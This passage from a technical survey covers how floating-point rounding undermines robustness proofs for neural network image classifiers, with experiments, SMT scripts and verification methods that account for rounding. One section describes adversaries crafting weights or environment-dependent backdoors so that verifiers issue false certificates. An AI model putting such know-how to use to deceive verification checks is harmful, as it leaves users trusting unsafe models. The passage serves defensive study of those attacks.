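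Tobler and colleagues also found two programming errors unrelated to rounding, and such errors can evidently do more damage than rounding. One of them made the program report a certified accuracy of 98.42% for a deliberately altered MNIST model, although they found adversarial examples within the certified radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images.

Their own certifier calculates with exact fractions, and they proved the code correct in Dafny, a language for writing programs together with machine-checked proofs. Exact arithmetic removes the verifier's rounding but not the network's. The proof for the small network used exact whole-number multiples of u, and it still did not apply to the float32 code. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, likewise noted that results from exact optimisers hold only for software that also runs the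 network exactly, and they knew of no deep learning library that did.

In their 2025 paper *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász and colleagues distinguish theoretical soundness from practical soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the output of the real-arithmetic network, even though the verifier computes in floating point. It is practically sound if its bounds always contain the output of the deployed network. They argue that none of the leading verifiers they knew of was practically sound.

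*TorchLean* (2026), which describes a way to formalise networks in the proof assistant Lean, draws the same distinction and adds another source of mismatch. A network is typically exported from PyTorch to an ONNX file and then loaded into the verifier, and its meaning can change at each conversion. Training precision can matter too. *Lipschitz Thinking* mentions a recent training method that saves computation by enforcing its Lipschitz limit in reduced precision, so whether the Lipschitz constant is valid depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline.

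### The environment

A deployed network's output depends on the number format, the order of the operations and the hardware, which Szász and colleagues together call the environment. For example, in a network for MNIST, each node of the first hidden layer adds up 784 products, and ONNX does not specify the order.

Cordeiro and colleagues list several reasons why the order of operations, and even the operations themselves, vary. Graphics processors and multi-core chips split a sum into parts and compute them in parallel, which makes results non-deterministic. Some software chooses between algorithms for the same convolution at run time, and one study found that this choice was itself non-deterministic on graphics processors. Software may also fuse neighbouring layers to save time. Standard mathematical functions such as exp are often not correctly rounded, and the details differ between compilers.

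The rounding rule can vary. When Murray tested the TensorFlow library, its float32 and float64 code replaced results extremely close to 0 with 0, contrary to the default in the floating-point standard. There was no supported way to turn this off, so Murray ran the experiments on different software.

If the environment can vary from run to run, one input has a set of possible outputs. For the sum of 2⁵³, 1 and −2⁵³ in float64, the set is {0, 1}, because the result depends on which two numbers are added first. Ten numbers can be grouped for addition in 34,459,425 ways, though many usually give the same result.

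This changes the formula to prove. Let f be the real-arithmetic network, with class A when the output is positive, and D the perturbation set. The usual robustness property is

∀x (x ∈ D ⇒ f(x) > 0).

Now let F_E(x) be the set of outputs that the deployed network can produce for x in the environment E. Szász and colleagues' version for deployed networks adds "for all possible outputs". In our notation, it is

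∀x (x ∈ D ⇒ ∀y (y ∈ F_E(x) ⇒ y > 0)).

Neither formula implies the other, because f(x) need not be in F_E(x). At the corner in the small-network example, f(x) is 3u while the only possible float32 output is 0.

The new quantifier is universal, so negate-and-refute still works in principle. The negation is

∃x ∃y (x ∈ D ∧ y ∈ F_E(x) ∧ y ≤ 0).

A counterexample is now an input x together with an output y that the environment can produce. Running the network once on x may give a different, harmless output, so someone confirming the counterexample may also need to know the order of operations that produces y.

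The letter E is neither bound nor fixed in this formula. Until somebody specifies the environment, it is an open formula with a missing parameter, like the robustness property with an unspecified ε. There is one important difference. With a free ε, *unsat* still covers the radius we care about, but no ordinary verifier searches over environments. It uses real arithmetic instead, which is generally not one of the environments in which the network will run, so *unsat* may cover none of them. (The `real` type that Roy and colleagues added to VNN-LIB at least makes this substitution visible.)

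We can close the formula in two ways. We can fix E by describing one exact combination of software, settings and hardware, but the proof may no longer apply after the next library update. Or we can put ∀E in front, ranging over a stated class of environments. The proof then still applies after any change within the class, but there is more to prove.

### What interval bounds cover

Outward-rounded interval arithmetic makes every interval slightly wider than the exact one, but Szász and colleagues prove that this extra width does not always account for rounding in the network. Interval analysis and its variants can be theoretically sound without being practically sound.

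The verifier's bounds contain the deployed network's output when the verifier performs the same operations in the same order and number format as the network. Suppose the verifier's intervals for a and b contain the network's values for a and b. The exact sum of those two values then lies between the exact sum of the lower endpoints and the exact sum of the upper endpoints. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so the network's sum, rounded to nearest, cannot be below the lower sum rounded down or above the upper sum rounded up. The same argument works for multiplication and ReLU, so it extends through the whole network as long as no number becomes too large for the format.

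The argument fails if the verifier and the deployed code perform the operations in different orders. A verifier that evaluates (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 in float64 gets the interval [1, 1], because no step needs rounding. Deployed code that evaluates (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ outputs 0. The interval contains only the exact real value, so it excludes the deployed output.

A difference in precision has the same effect. For (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴, a float64 verifier also gets [1, 1], while a float32 network outputs 0. A float32 verifier would round the first sum outward to [2²⁴, 2²⁴ + 2] and end with [0, 2], which contains the outputs of both the float32 and the float64 network. So making the verifier more precise can make its bounds less likely to contain the deployed network's output, and exact arithmetic does not account for rounding at all.

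The linear bounds from the previous section have a related problem. They rely on two occurrences of x₁ cancelling exactly, as they do in real arithmetic. In the deployed network, each occurrence is rounded separately before the two are combined, which can leave a small remainder.

A sum of 784 terms can be computed in too many orders to cover them all by trying each one. Szász and colleagues argue that practical soundness is significantly harder to achieve computationally than theoretical soundness.

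### Counterexamples that depend on the machine

The mismatch also affects *sat* answers, because a counterexample over the reals may not violate the property when we run the deployed network on it. In earlier years, the organisers of VNN-COMP accepted a counterexample if it broke the constraints by no more than a small tolerance. But loosening the constraints can make a property false even though it is true as written. As Ladner and colleagues note, two tools could then give opposite answers and both count as correct.

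In 2026 the organisers ran every input submitted as a counterexample through one fixed version of ONNX Runtime, the standard software for executing ONNX files. The input had to satisfy its constraints exactly. If the output also satisfied its constraints exactly, the counterexample was valid and refuted any tool that had answered *unsat*. If the output missed by at most 10⁻⁴, the tool that submitted the counterexample still got its points, but the counterexample did not count against other tools.

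Under these rules, an exact solver could lose points for an answer that is correct over the real numbers. If the small-network example were a competition instance, one tool might return *unsat* and another might submit the corner as a counterexample. A float32 run computes a score of exactly 0 at the corner, which satisfies s ≤ 0, so the first tool would be penalized for a wrong answer. That seems defensible if the aim is to verify the networks people run, but most of the tools reason about real arithmetic.

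Ladner and colleagues describe the rule as a compromise. Fixing the runtime makes the verdicts reproducible, but very close to a boundary, whether a counterexample is valid still depends on the implementation.

### False proofs for trained networks

Jia and Rinard provided the first systematic evidence on whether these failures occur in normally trained networks. They trained networks to be robust at ℓ∞ distances of 0.1 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. Then they used MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming, to prove robustness at particular images.

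They did not use the test images unchanged. For each of 32 images per dataset, they reduced the brightness until the verifier could only just prove robustness, and then looked for a nearby image that the running network classified differently. They repeated this for five ways of computing convolutions in PyTorch. The numbers of false proofs they found, out of 32, were:

| Convolution method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
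| --- | --- | --- |
| Processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Processor, default | 3 | 12 |
| Graphics card, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| Graphics card, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| Graphics card, Winograd | 7 | 25 |

That makes 82 false proofs in 320 attempts, with every method affected. The Winograd algorithm is faster than the others but has larger rounding errors, and it accounts for 32 of the 82. A network with the same weights and the same proof can therefore be safer on one piece of software than on another.

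When Jia and Rinard also changed a single pixel by up to a millionth, the scores fluctuated irregularly. No ReLU changed phase, so in real arithmetic the scores would have changed linearly. The fluctuations are smaller versions of the jump in the 2²⁴ example.

MIPVerify relies on an optimiser that itself computes in floating point, so some of the false proofs in the experiment could come from rounding in the verifier instead of the network. The experiment also did not settle whether less exact verifiers are safer. CROWN, an incomplete verifier, proved robustness at 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but at none of the darkened ones. It underestimates robustness, and here the underestimate was larger than the rounding error.

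Murray's 2026 study addresses both points. It uses Tobler and colleagues' certifier, which does no rounding of its own and underestimates robustness because it relies on one Lipschitz constant for the entire input space. Murray asked whether this underestimate is large enough to offset the network's rounding error.

Strictly speaking, a robustness proof over the reals does not guarantee how the deployed float32 network behaves. Murray took three ordinarily trained float32 models, for MNIST, Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, and searched near the decision boundary for certified inputs with a differently classified neighbour inside the certified radius. Murray found such inputs for every model and stopped after collecting 30 for each. A separate program confirmed each distance and certificate in exact arithmetic.

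However, the radii were only about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ in ℓ2 distance. The standard radii for these models, 0.3, 0.25 and 0.141, are at least 70,000 times larger. The reference inputs were also points that the search had moved close to the boundary rather than test images, although they were still recognisable as pictures.

A second search asked what a user of the certifier would want to know. It took the unchanged test images that the certifier had certified at the standard radius and looked for ordinary 8-bit images within that radius that the float32 network classified differently. For the three trained models it found none. Murray then repeated the search on versions of the models whose weights an adversary had chosen in order to enlarge the rounding errors:

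| Model | Standard radius | False certificates, ordinary weights | False certificates, adversary's weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 0.3 | none found | 24 (0.25%) |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | none found | 204 (2.5%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | none found | 370 (7.9%) |

The percentages are shares of the certified images. They are lower bounds because the search can miss counterexamples, so "none found" does not mean that none exist.

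### Ordinary models and untrusted models

The result for the ordinary models is reassuring, and Murray's explanation makes it more so. A certified image can have a differently classified neighbour only if the rounding errors at the two images together exceed the sum of the margin by which the certified image passed the check and the amount by which the Lipschitz bound overestimates the real change. In a normally trained float32 network, the errors are very small and most images pass by a wide margin. As a rough guide, if the margins in a test set were spread evenly between 0 and 1, about one image in a million would have a margin below 10⁻⁶.

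This reassurance depends on several things that the proof doesn't cover, including the number format. Shorter formats are attractive because they save time, memory and power, but with float16, a 16-bit format, Murray's first search found false certificates at radii from about 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 9 × 10⁻³. The largest of these is 3% of the standard MNIST radius. With float64, the radii were at most 5 × 10⁻¹⁵.

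The risk also depends on who chooses the inputs. Jia and Rinard obtained false proofs for trained networks at distances of practical interest by changing only the brightness of an image, which put it at the very edge of what the verifier could prove. Such images are rare among photographs, but an attacker who can submit any image can make one. A complete verifier also gives less protection here than a conservative one because it certifies images right up to the exact threshold.

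The situation is worse when the weights come from somebody the user does not trust, for instance in a model downloaded from the internet. Then the size of the rounding errors is under that person's control, and several groups have shown that it can be abused:

- *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, from 2021, reported networks whose actual robustness differed radically from what a complete verifier computed.
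- Jia and Rinard showed that networks designed for the purpose could mislead even the more cautious verifier CROWN.
- Szász and colleagues built networks that behave differently depending on the environment, and these misled every verifier they tested.

Ordinary testing might not expose such a model. Murray's altered MNIST network lost only 0.07 percentage points of test accuracy, and the other two networks each lost less than 2 points. The certifier could not detect the change either, because in real arithmetic the altered networks were almost the same functions as the originals, with the same Lipschitz constants and nearly identical margins. A larger Lipschitz constant would not help, because rounding can change the output by a fixed amount no matter how close two inputs are.

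Accepting only 8-bit images does not remove the risk, because both images in each of these counterexamples were already 8-bit. For a model from an untrusted source, a robustness proof over the reals is therefore weak evidence about the deployed network unless someone has also bounded that model's rounding errors.

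## Verification that accounts for rounding

To get a proof that holds for the running network, we can put every rounding step into the formula. This is exact, but it scales badly. We can instead keep the proof over the reals and require enough spare margin to absorb the largest possible rounding error. This check is fast, but it rejects some inputs at which the network is robust.

### Floating-point formulas

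SMT-LIB has a theory of floating-point numbers, in which operations such as `fp.add` round their results as a processor does. Each operation takes a rounding mode, such as RNE for the usual round-to-nearest rule. The script below returns to the input x₀ ≈ (0.875, 0.458) from the previous section, where the small network is robust over the reals for ε = 1/8 but float32 code is not:

```
(set-logic QF_BVFP)
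(define-fun relu ((z Float32)) Float32
  (ite (fp.gt z (_ +zero 8 24)) z (_ +zero 8 24)))
(declare-const x1 Float32)
(declare-const x2 Float32)
(define-fun h1 () Float32 (relu (fp.add RNE x1 x2)))
(define-fun h2 () Float32 (relu (fp.sub RNE x1 x2)))
(define-fun s () Float32 (fp.sub RNE h1 (fp.add RNE h2 h2)))
(assert (fp.leq ((_ to_fp 8 24) #x3f400002) x1
                ((_ to_fp 8 24) #x3f800001)))
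(assert (fp.leq ((_ to_fp 8 24) #x3eaaaaad) x2
                ((_ to_fp 8 24) #x3f155556)))
(assert (not (fp.gt s (_ +zero 8 24))))      ; not class A
(check-sat)                                  ; sat
```

The hexadecimal numbers are the bit patterns of the limits on x₁ and x₂. We calculate these limits exactly beforehand, because a subtraction such as x₁ − 0.875 inside the formula could round. The upper limit on x₂ is not a float32 number, so the script uses the next float32 number below it, which excludes no possible input. The solver returns *sat*, and one counterexample is the corner that float32 code puts in class B.

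Every query of this kind is decidable, because each float32 variable has at most 2³² values and a program could try them all. This remains true with alternating quantifiers, and with functions such as exp if the formula fixes their rounded values, so Tarski's problem does not arise. But the square in this example already contains about 29 trillion float32 inputs, and an image has hundreds of pixels.

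Solvers therefore usually use bit-blasting, which replaces each number with its bits and each operation with the logic circuit that computes it. In the sum of the two-bit numbers a₁a₀ and b₁b₀, for example, the lowest bit is "a₀ or b₀ but not both", and the carry is "a₀ and b₀". The next bit combines a₁, b₁ and the carry in the same way. The resulting formula has only true-or-false variables, and the solver passes it to a SAT solver.

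These formulas become very large. Multiplying two float32 numbers means multiplying two 24-bit significands, which takes up to 576 one-bit products before any adding or rounding. A first layer with 784 inputs and 64 nodes has 50,176 multiplications, so it can need nearly 29 million one-bit products. Bit-blasting also hides that the bits form numbers, so a SAT solver has to work through all the carries to cancel two occurrences of x₁, which linear arithmetic can do in one step.

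### Quantised networks

Exact formulas are more manageable for quantised networks that compute with small whole numbers. In a common scheme, a node multiplies whole-number inputs by whole-number weights, adds everything up exactly, divides by a power of two and rounds down. It then limits the result to a fixed range:

y = max(0, min(2ᴺ − 1, ⌊(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b) / 2ᵏ⌋)).

For example, suppose we store the small network's inputs as whole numbers of eighths, so that (5, 5) means (5/8, 5/8), and each hidden node divides its sum by 4 and rounds down. Without rounding, the division does not affect the class, and the network is robust at (5, 5) for a radius of two steps, because the lowest score before the division is 3·3 − 7 = 2, at the corner (7, 3). With rounding, the hidden nodes at that corner are ⌊10/4⌋ = 2 and ⌊4/4⌋ = 1, so the score is 2 − 2·1 = 0 and the class changes to B.

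This square has only 25 inputs, so we can check them all. For larger networks, a solver can use SMT-LIB's theory of bit-vectors, which are fixed-length strings of bits with the usual integer operations. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić made such formulas smaller in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) by first computing an interval for every node. If the interval shows that a node can never reach its upper limit, for instance, the formula can omit that case. The intervals also show how many bits each variable needs.

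They tested their encoding on a 6-bit MNIST network with 52,650 parameters. At a radius of four steps, the solver finished one of 97 instances with the earlier encoding and 54 with theirs. Over all radii, the median time for solved instances fell from 2,798 seconds to 5. Most of the improvement came from the intervals. Without them, the solver finished 107 of 391 instances instead of 318.

Integer programming is an alternative to bit-vectors, because rounding down needs only linear constraints. For a whole number t, y = ⌊t/2ᵏ⌋ exactly when y is a whole number and 2ᵏy ≤ t ≤ 2ᵏy + 2ᵏ − 1. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) presents BFAVerifier, a tool that checks whether a network stays safe if an attacker flips bits in the stored weights. The tool first computes an overestimate of the possible outputs and creates an exact mixed-integer program only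 if that is inconclusive.

Henzinger and colleagues also proved that verifying quantised networks is PSPACE-hard, whereas verifying ReLU networks over the reals is NP-complete. PSPACE contains the problems a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and most researchers believe it is larger than NP. One problem in PSPACE is deciding Boolean formulas with alternating quantifiers, such as ∀p ∃q (p ≠ q).

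The proof stores all cases of such a formula in the bits of one long number. Here p is false in one case and true in the other, so one node outputs the constant bits 01. The network's input supplies the bits for q, one for each case, and the postcondition compares the two numbers bit by bit. The input 10 differs from 01 in both places, so the formula is true. A purely existential query can therefore encode alternating quantifiers.

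With k universally quantified variables, the numbers need 2ᵏ bits. The query stays short because writing down this length takes only about k binary digits. The theorem depends on allowing numbers this long. It also depends on a postcondition that can combine them bit by bit, which Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge is more than most specifications need. If every number has at most 32 bits, a counterexample is short and we can check it by running the network, so the problem is in NP. The theorem therefore does not explain why 8-bit networks are hard to verify in practice.

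### Verifying the program

Another way to include rounding is to verify the source code that runs the network. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 C programs. The programs, 450 safe and 462 unsafe, range from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. For functions of one float32 input, the researchers established the right answer by trying every possible value.

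One program checks that softsign, x/(|x| + 1), never decreases as x increases. This is true over the reals but false in float32. At x = 15, the result is 15/16 = 0.9375. Increasing x by 3 × 2⁻²⁰ should increase the denominator by the same amount, but the exact sum lies halfway between two float32 numbers and rounds up, so the denominator increases by 4 × 2⁻²⁰. The result falls to about 0.93749994.

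With 15 minutes of processor time per program, the verifiers gave the correct answer for 11% of the programs on average and a wrong one for 3%, so roughly one in five of their answers was wrong. Manino and colleagues conclude that these tools cannot reliably check more than one layer at a time. They suspected that part of the problem was missing definitions for functions such as exp, whose rounding the C standard does not specify, but supplying explicit code for these functions hardly helped.

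The benchmark also includes networks from VNN-COMP, which the researchers translated into C. They left out two of the 208 unsafe properties because none of the known counterexamples worked on the C version. For the safe properties, they had to rely on proofs over the reals, which do not guarantee that the C version is safe.

### Adding a rounding allowance

Murray keeps the real-number proof and adds an allowance for rounding. The method starts from the Lipschitz check, which certifies an input x if the score of its class exceeds every other class's score by more than L·ε.

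We cannot simply use a Lipschitz constant for the floating-point network instead. In the previous section's example, float32 code for (2²⁴ + x) − 2²⁴ jumps from 0 to 2 when x changes by 2⁻²³. Any Lipschitz constant would have to be at least 2²⁴, or about 17 million, which is useless for certification. (Over finitely many inputs some constant always exists, but over the reals a function with such jumps has none.)

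Murray therefore applies L only to the real-arithmetic network and bounds the difference between the two networks separately. Let m(x) be the lead over one rival in real arithmetic and m̂(x) the lead in floating point. Suppose that they differ by at most E₀ at x itself and by at most E at every input x′ within ε of x. Then

m̂(x′) ≥ m(x′) − E
≥ m(x) − L·ε − E
≥ m̂(x) − E₀ − L·ε − E.

The first step moves from floating point to real arithmetic at x′, the second uses the Lipschitz constant, and the third moves back to floating point at x. If the last line is positive, so is m̂(x′), and x′ keeps its class. The new check is therefore

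m̂(x) > L·ε + E₀ + E

for every rival.

We can apply the new check to the small network at x₀, again using u = 2⁻²⁵ as the unit and ℓ∞ distance, for which L = 4. For ε = 1/8, L·ε is 1/2, or 16,777,216u. Float32 code computes a score of 16,777,218u at x₀, which is only 2u higher. Rounding can change the score by up to 4u at each input, so the allowance E₀ + E is 8u. The 2u margin is smaller than this allowance, so the check correctly fails. At ε = 0.12, the score exceeds L·ε by about 0.02, so the check passes easily.

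### Bounding the rounding error

For larger networks, the allowance comes from a standard bound on the error of a sum. Let ρ be the largest relative error of a single rounded operation, which is 2⁻²⁴ for float32. Each addition then multiplies the exact result by 1 + δ, for some δ between −ρ and ρ. In a sum of n numbers, each number passes through at most n − 1 additions and so picks up at most n − 1 such factors. As *TAO* (2025) derives step by step, the computed sum therefore differs from the exact one by at most

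γₙ₋₁·(|x₁| + … + |xₙ|), where γₘ = mρ/(1 − mρ).

In a neural network, each term is a rounded product, which adds one more rounding factor, so the bound uses γₙ. For 784 inputs in float32, γₙ is about 0.00005.

Murray uses this bound to follow the error through the network. If the values entering layer ℓ are off by at most Dₗ₋₁ in ℓ2 distance, the values leaving it are off by at most

Dₗ = αₗ·Dₗ₋₁ + βₗ.

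The factor αₗ is roughly the spectral norm of the layer's weights, which is the most they can stretch a vector. The term βₗ covers the layer's own rounding errors, which grow with the number of inputs and the size of the values. The error starts at D₀ = 0 because the input is already a float32 number. ReLU adds no error, since it returns either its input or 0. Sigmoid and tanh do round, so the theorem does not cover them.

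The calculation must cover every x′ in the ball, so it uses an upper limit on the size of the values in each layer, starting from the length of x plus ε. For the last layer, it adds the rounding errors of the two competing scores, because the network computes them separately and their errors may not cancel.

The error bound is valid only if no number becomes too large for the format. In float16, whose largest finite value is 65,504, the sum (60,000 + 60,000) − 60,000 gives infinity, although the exact result is 60,000. The certifier therefore requires that, in each layer, the sum of the absolute values of the products stays below the format's maximum, with room for rounding and the bias. It uses the previous layer's error bound to check this, so it alternates between calculating error bounds and checking for overflow as it moves through the network.

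The verifier must not underestimate the spectral norms either. For any matrix A, the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, is at least as large as the spectral norm. The spectral norm of AᵀA is the square of that of A. We can therefore bound the spectral norm from above by repeatedly replacing A with AᵀA, taking the Frobenius norm of the result, and then taking a square root once for each replacement. For the small network's first layer, the bounds are 2, then 1.68, then 1.54, approaching the true value √2 ≈ 1.41. Tobler and colleagues did this with exact fractions, which took tens of hours for the CIFAR-10 model. Murray uses float64, adds a bound on its rounding error and takes 19.5 seconds.

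Murray proved the theory in Rocq, a program for writing and checking proofs, with ten textbook properties of the spectral norm as extra axioms. Murray used Claude Code and ChatGPT to help develop the proofs, and audited the definitions, axioms and theorem statements. The certifier is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python. The Rocq proofs assume the standard treatment of numbers very close to 0. For software that replaces these numbers with 0, as TensorFlow does, Murray shows on paper how to enlarge the allowance.

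### What the allowance costs

The allowance makes certification stricter, so Murray measured how much certified accuracy it costs. The certifier can reduce the loss by also running the model in float64 on the input x. This reveals how large the rounding error at x and the values inside the network really are, so the certifier can replace some worst-case estimates. For comparison, Murray ran GPUPoly, part of the verifier ERAN, which uses linear bounds and also allows for the network's rounding. The certified accuracies, in per cent, were:

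| Dataset | Lipschitz, reals | Lipschitz, float32 | Lipschitz, float32 with measurements | GPUPoly, reals | GPUPoly, float32 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 | 97.09 | 96.73 |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 | 49.43 | 17.49 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 | 41.26 | 3.00 |
| Handwritten characters, 62 classes | 75.37 | 74.54 | 75.01 | 74.46 | 52.13 |
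| Handwritten characters, 47 classes | 71.25 | 68.33 | 70.06 | 54.54 | 0.69 |

Allowing for rounding makes little difference except on CIFAR-10. Rounding errors grow with the length of the input vector, whereas L·ε grows with the radius. For CIFAR-10, the certifier's bound on the input's length is 207 times the radius, compared with 35 times for the network that distinguishes 62 character classes. The size of the network is not the reason, because both networks have the same hidden layers.

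GPUPoly loses more because it allows for rounding at every product in its analysis, and the allowances compound from layer to layer. It also took 92 to 547 milliseconds per image on a graphics processor, while the Lipschitz certifier took 2 to 16 milliseconds on a laptop.

The comparison favours GPUPoly in two respects. GPUPoly had to verify only an ℓ∞ box inside the ℓ2 ball, and the version tested does not fully account for rounding in additions. Murray had modified it to analyse the networks in float64 because its own float32 mode certified almost nothing on four of the five models. However, all these networks were trained to have small Lipschitz constants, which the Lipschitz check needs, so the ranking might differ on ordinary networks.

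The number format matters more than the choice of tool. In float64 neither tool loses any certificates, and in float16 neither certifies anything. The new check rejects every false certificate from the previous section. It certifies no images at the standard radii for the networks with an adversary's weights, which is safe but gives the user no guarantee.

### Sums in any order

Exact formulas and C programs specify one order of addition, so a proof about them does not cover a graphics processor whose order varies between runs. The solver could search for an order as part of the counterexample, but a long sum has far too many possible orders.

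Interval bounds computed for one order of additions can also exclude the result of another order, as in the previous section. The γ bound holds for every order because no term in a sum of n terms can pass through more than n − 1 additions. For the sum of 2⁵³, 1 and −2⁵³ in float64, it allows an error of slightly more than 4, which covers both possible results, 0 and 1.

Murray's allowance uses this bound for every weighted sum, so the argument covers parallel hardware that changes the order of addition. The Rocq proof covers only left-to-right sums, and the extension to other orders relies on the textbook result. Neither covers software that replaces the sum with a different calculation, such as Winograd convolution, which multiplies combinations of inputs and weights instead of the original pairs. Murray also leaves fused operations and chips that mix number formats to future work.

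GPUPoly's developers say that its original version also covers additions in any order, and Murray assumes this is true. In *On the Challenges of Sound Verification of Neural Networks*, Szász (2026) describes two further verifiers that handle changes in the order of addition, FPSoundIBP and FPSoundSymbolic. According to Szász, these are the only verifiers that can bound the errors behind the Szeged group's backdoors, the networks that misbehave only in certain environments. In February 2026 this work was still being prepared for publication.

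An interval method can also be part of a complete search. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Floating-Point Neural Network Verification with MILP*, replace floating-point operations with intervals of real numbers that contain the rounded results. Their tool, FMIPVerify, then uses mixed-integer programming to verify the interval network exactly. Such a proof assumes a particular order of addition if the intervals bound each addition separately, but it can cover every order if they bound the whole sum. The method has so far handled only small networks, with MNIST images reduced to 7 × 7 pixels.

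### Choosing arithmetic that is easier to verify

Engineers can make the deployed system more predictable instead of proving more about it. A deterministic kernel, a graphics processor routine that adds numbers in the same order on every run, removes the variation between runs. However, whoever writes the proof still needs to know which order the kernel uses, and a software update or a new chip can change it.

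Source code can specify the order of operations. Manino and colleagues used two tools, onnx2c and keras2c, that turn a network into plain C for microcontrollers. A proof about this code applies to the device if the compiler preserves that order, so engineers have to switch off "fast math" options, which allow reordering. This approach suits small devices that calculate sequentially. On a graphics processor, fixing the order would sacrifice some speed.

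Whole-number arithmetic removes the problem, because exact sums do not depend on the order of addition, provided the chip's register is wide enough for the largest possible sum. Henzinger and colleagues state that summing n products of k-bit numbers requires 2k + log₂ n + 1 bits. For 8-bit numbers and 3,072 inputs this is 29 bits, so the usual 32-bit register is enough. A bit-exact proof about a quantised network can therefore cover parallel hardware even though the proof assumes one order. But quantisation often lowers accuracy, and the proof has to be about the quantised network, because rounding the weights changes the function it computes.

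If the register is too narrow for the sums, the result can depend on how the chip handles overflow. Suppose an 8-bit register holds numbers from −128 to 127, and we add 100, 100 and −100. If numbers that are too large wrap around to the negative end, the result is 100 in any order. If the chip instead replaces them with 127, then (100 + 100) − 100 gives 27, while (100 − 100) + 100 gives 100.

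## What the formula's inputs have to do with real inputs

A proof that allows for rounding covers what the deployed code does on every input in the formula's perturbation set. Someone has to choose that set, usually as a stand-in for something harder to define, such as "every photograph of this stop sign". If the set leaves out photographs that the camera will take, the proof does not cover them. If it includes impossible pictures, a safe network may fail the check. If it includes pictures of something else, a network can pass only by misclassifying them.

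### Real numbers and 8-bit pixels

A camera typically stores each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, and software divides it by 255 before passing it to the network. The robustness formula also quantifies over the real numbers between these values. As with the yes-or-no input in the section on query languages, an *unsat* result still covers every valid input, but a counterexample may be an image that no camera can produce.

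For example, suppose the small network from earlier sections is given the reference image with pixel values 200 and 70, and ε = 0.01, which is 2.55 steps on the camera's scale. Measured in steps, the score near this image is 3k₂ − k₁, where k₁ and k₂ are the pixel values, so the reference image scores 10 and has class A. Over the reals, the lowest score is −0.2, at the corner (202.55, 67.45), so the robustness sentence is false. But a camera image has whole-number pixel values, so each pixel can differ by at most two steps. The lowest-scoring image within that limit is (202, 68), which scores 2 and is still in class A. Rounding the solver's counterexample to the nearest image gives (203, 67), which is outside the permitted distance because each pixel differs by three steps.

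Choosing ε as a whole number of steps removes the problem here, but not in general. Suppose a network takes one pixel k as its input and computes the score |k − 100.5| − 0.25, which requires two ReLUs. The score is negative only between 100.25 and 100.75, so every 8-bit image gets class A. Over the reals, though, the network is not robust at k = 100 for a radius of one step.

People who search for adversarial examples have the same difficulty. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes attacks that solve the problem over the reals and then round each pixel. Rounding rarely affects whether an attack succeeds when the changes are 10% of the brightness range, but it matters when they are much smaller. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) lists 29 attack methods whose adversarial examples can stop fooling the network when saved as ordinary images.

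The remedy is to quantify over the grid of 8-bit images. In the SMT script for the small network, we change the logic to QF_LIRA, which allows integers and reals together, and add:

```
(declare-const k1 Int)       ; pixel values on the camera's scale
(declare-const k2 Int)
(assert (= (* 255.0 x1) (to_real k1)))
(assert (= (* 255.0 x2) (to_real k2)))
```

*On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem* (2025) uses the same encoding in an integer program. An ℓ∞ limit gives linear constraints, and an ℓ2 limit gives a quadratic one.

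The grid makes the problem harder in principle. Over the reals, a network with two ReLUs needs at most four linear programs, one for each combination of phases. Over the grid, two ReLUs are enough to encode the NP-complete problem of whether some integers from a list a₁, …, aₙ add up to a target T. If the reference image is completely black and the radius is one step, every pixel kᵢ is 0 or 1. A network that computes |a₁k₁ + … + aₙkₙ − T| − 1/2 then has a negative score exactly when the integers with kᵢ = 1 add up to T. A sensible compromise is to solve the problem over the reals first, because an *unsat* result also holds for the grid, and to add the integer variables only if the counterexample is not a valid image.

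Restricting the formula to the grid does not limit it to photographs, because nearly every point on the grid is random noise. Rounding can also still invalidate a proof, as Murray's pairs of 8-bit images showed.

### Distance and appearance

An ℓ∞ or ℓ2 ball is meant to contain pictures that look the same as the original, but some changes that people hardly notice produce images far outside it. If we shift a white stroke on a black background one pixel to the right, the pixels along its edges go from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. The ℓ∞ distance is then 1, the largest possible, and a ball of that radius contains every possible image. A slight rotation has much the same effect.

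Large balls also contain pictures of other things. On MNIST, the ball of radius 0.5 around every digit contains the same uniform grey square. No network can classify a 3 and a 5 correctly and be robust within that radius of both, because it would have to assign the grey square two classes.

Trouble starts below 0.5. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for small changes that alter what a digit is. Their program took an MNIST image, found the closest training image of another class after trying small shifts and rotations, and moved the original towards it as far as the radius allowed. They also made some images by hand. An attempt succeeded if more than 70% of the people who labelled the result agreed on a new digit:

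| ℓ∞ radius | Made by the program | Made by hand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

They then tested a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at radius 0.4 on these images. Its labels matched the human labels on 60% of the program's images and 12% of the handmade ones. The certificates were correct. They guaranteed that the network would still label every image in the ball a "3", including those that people read as a 5.

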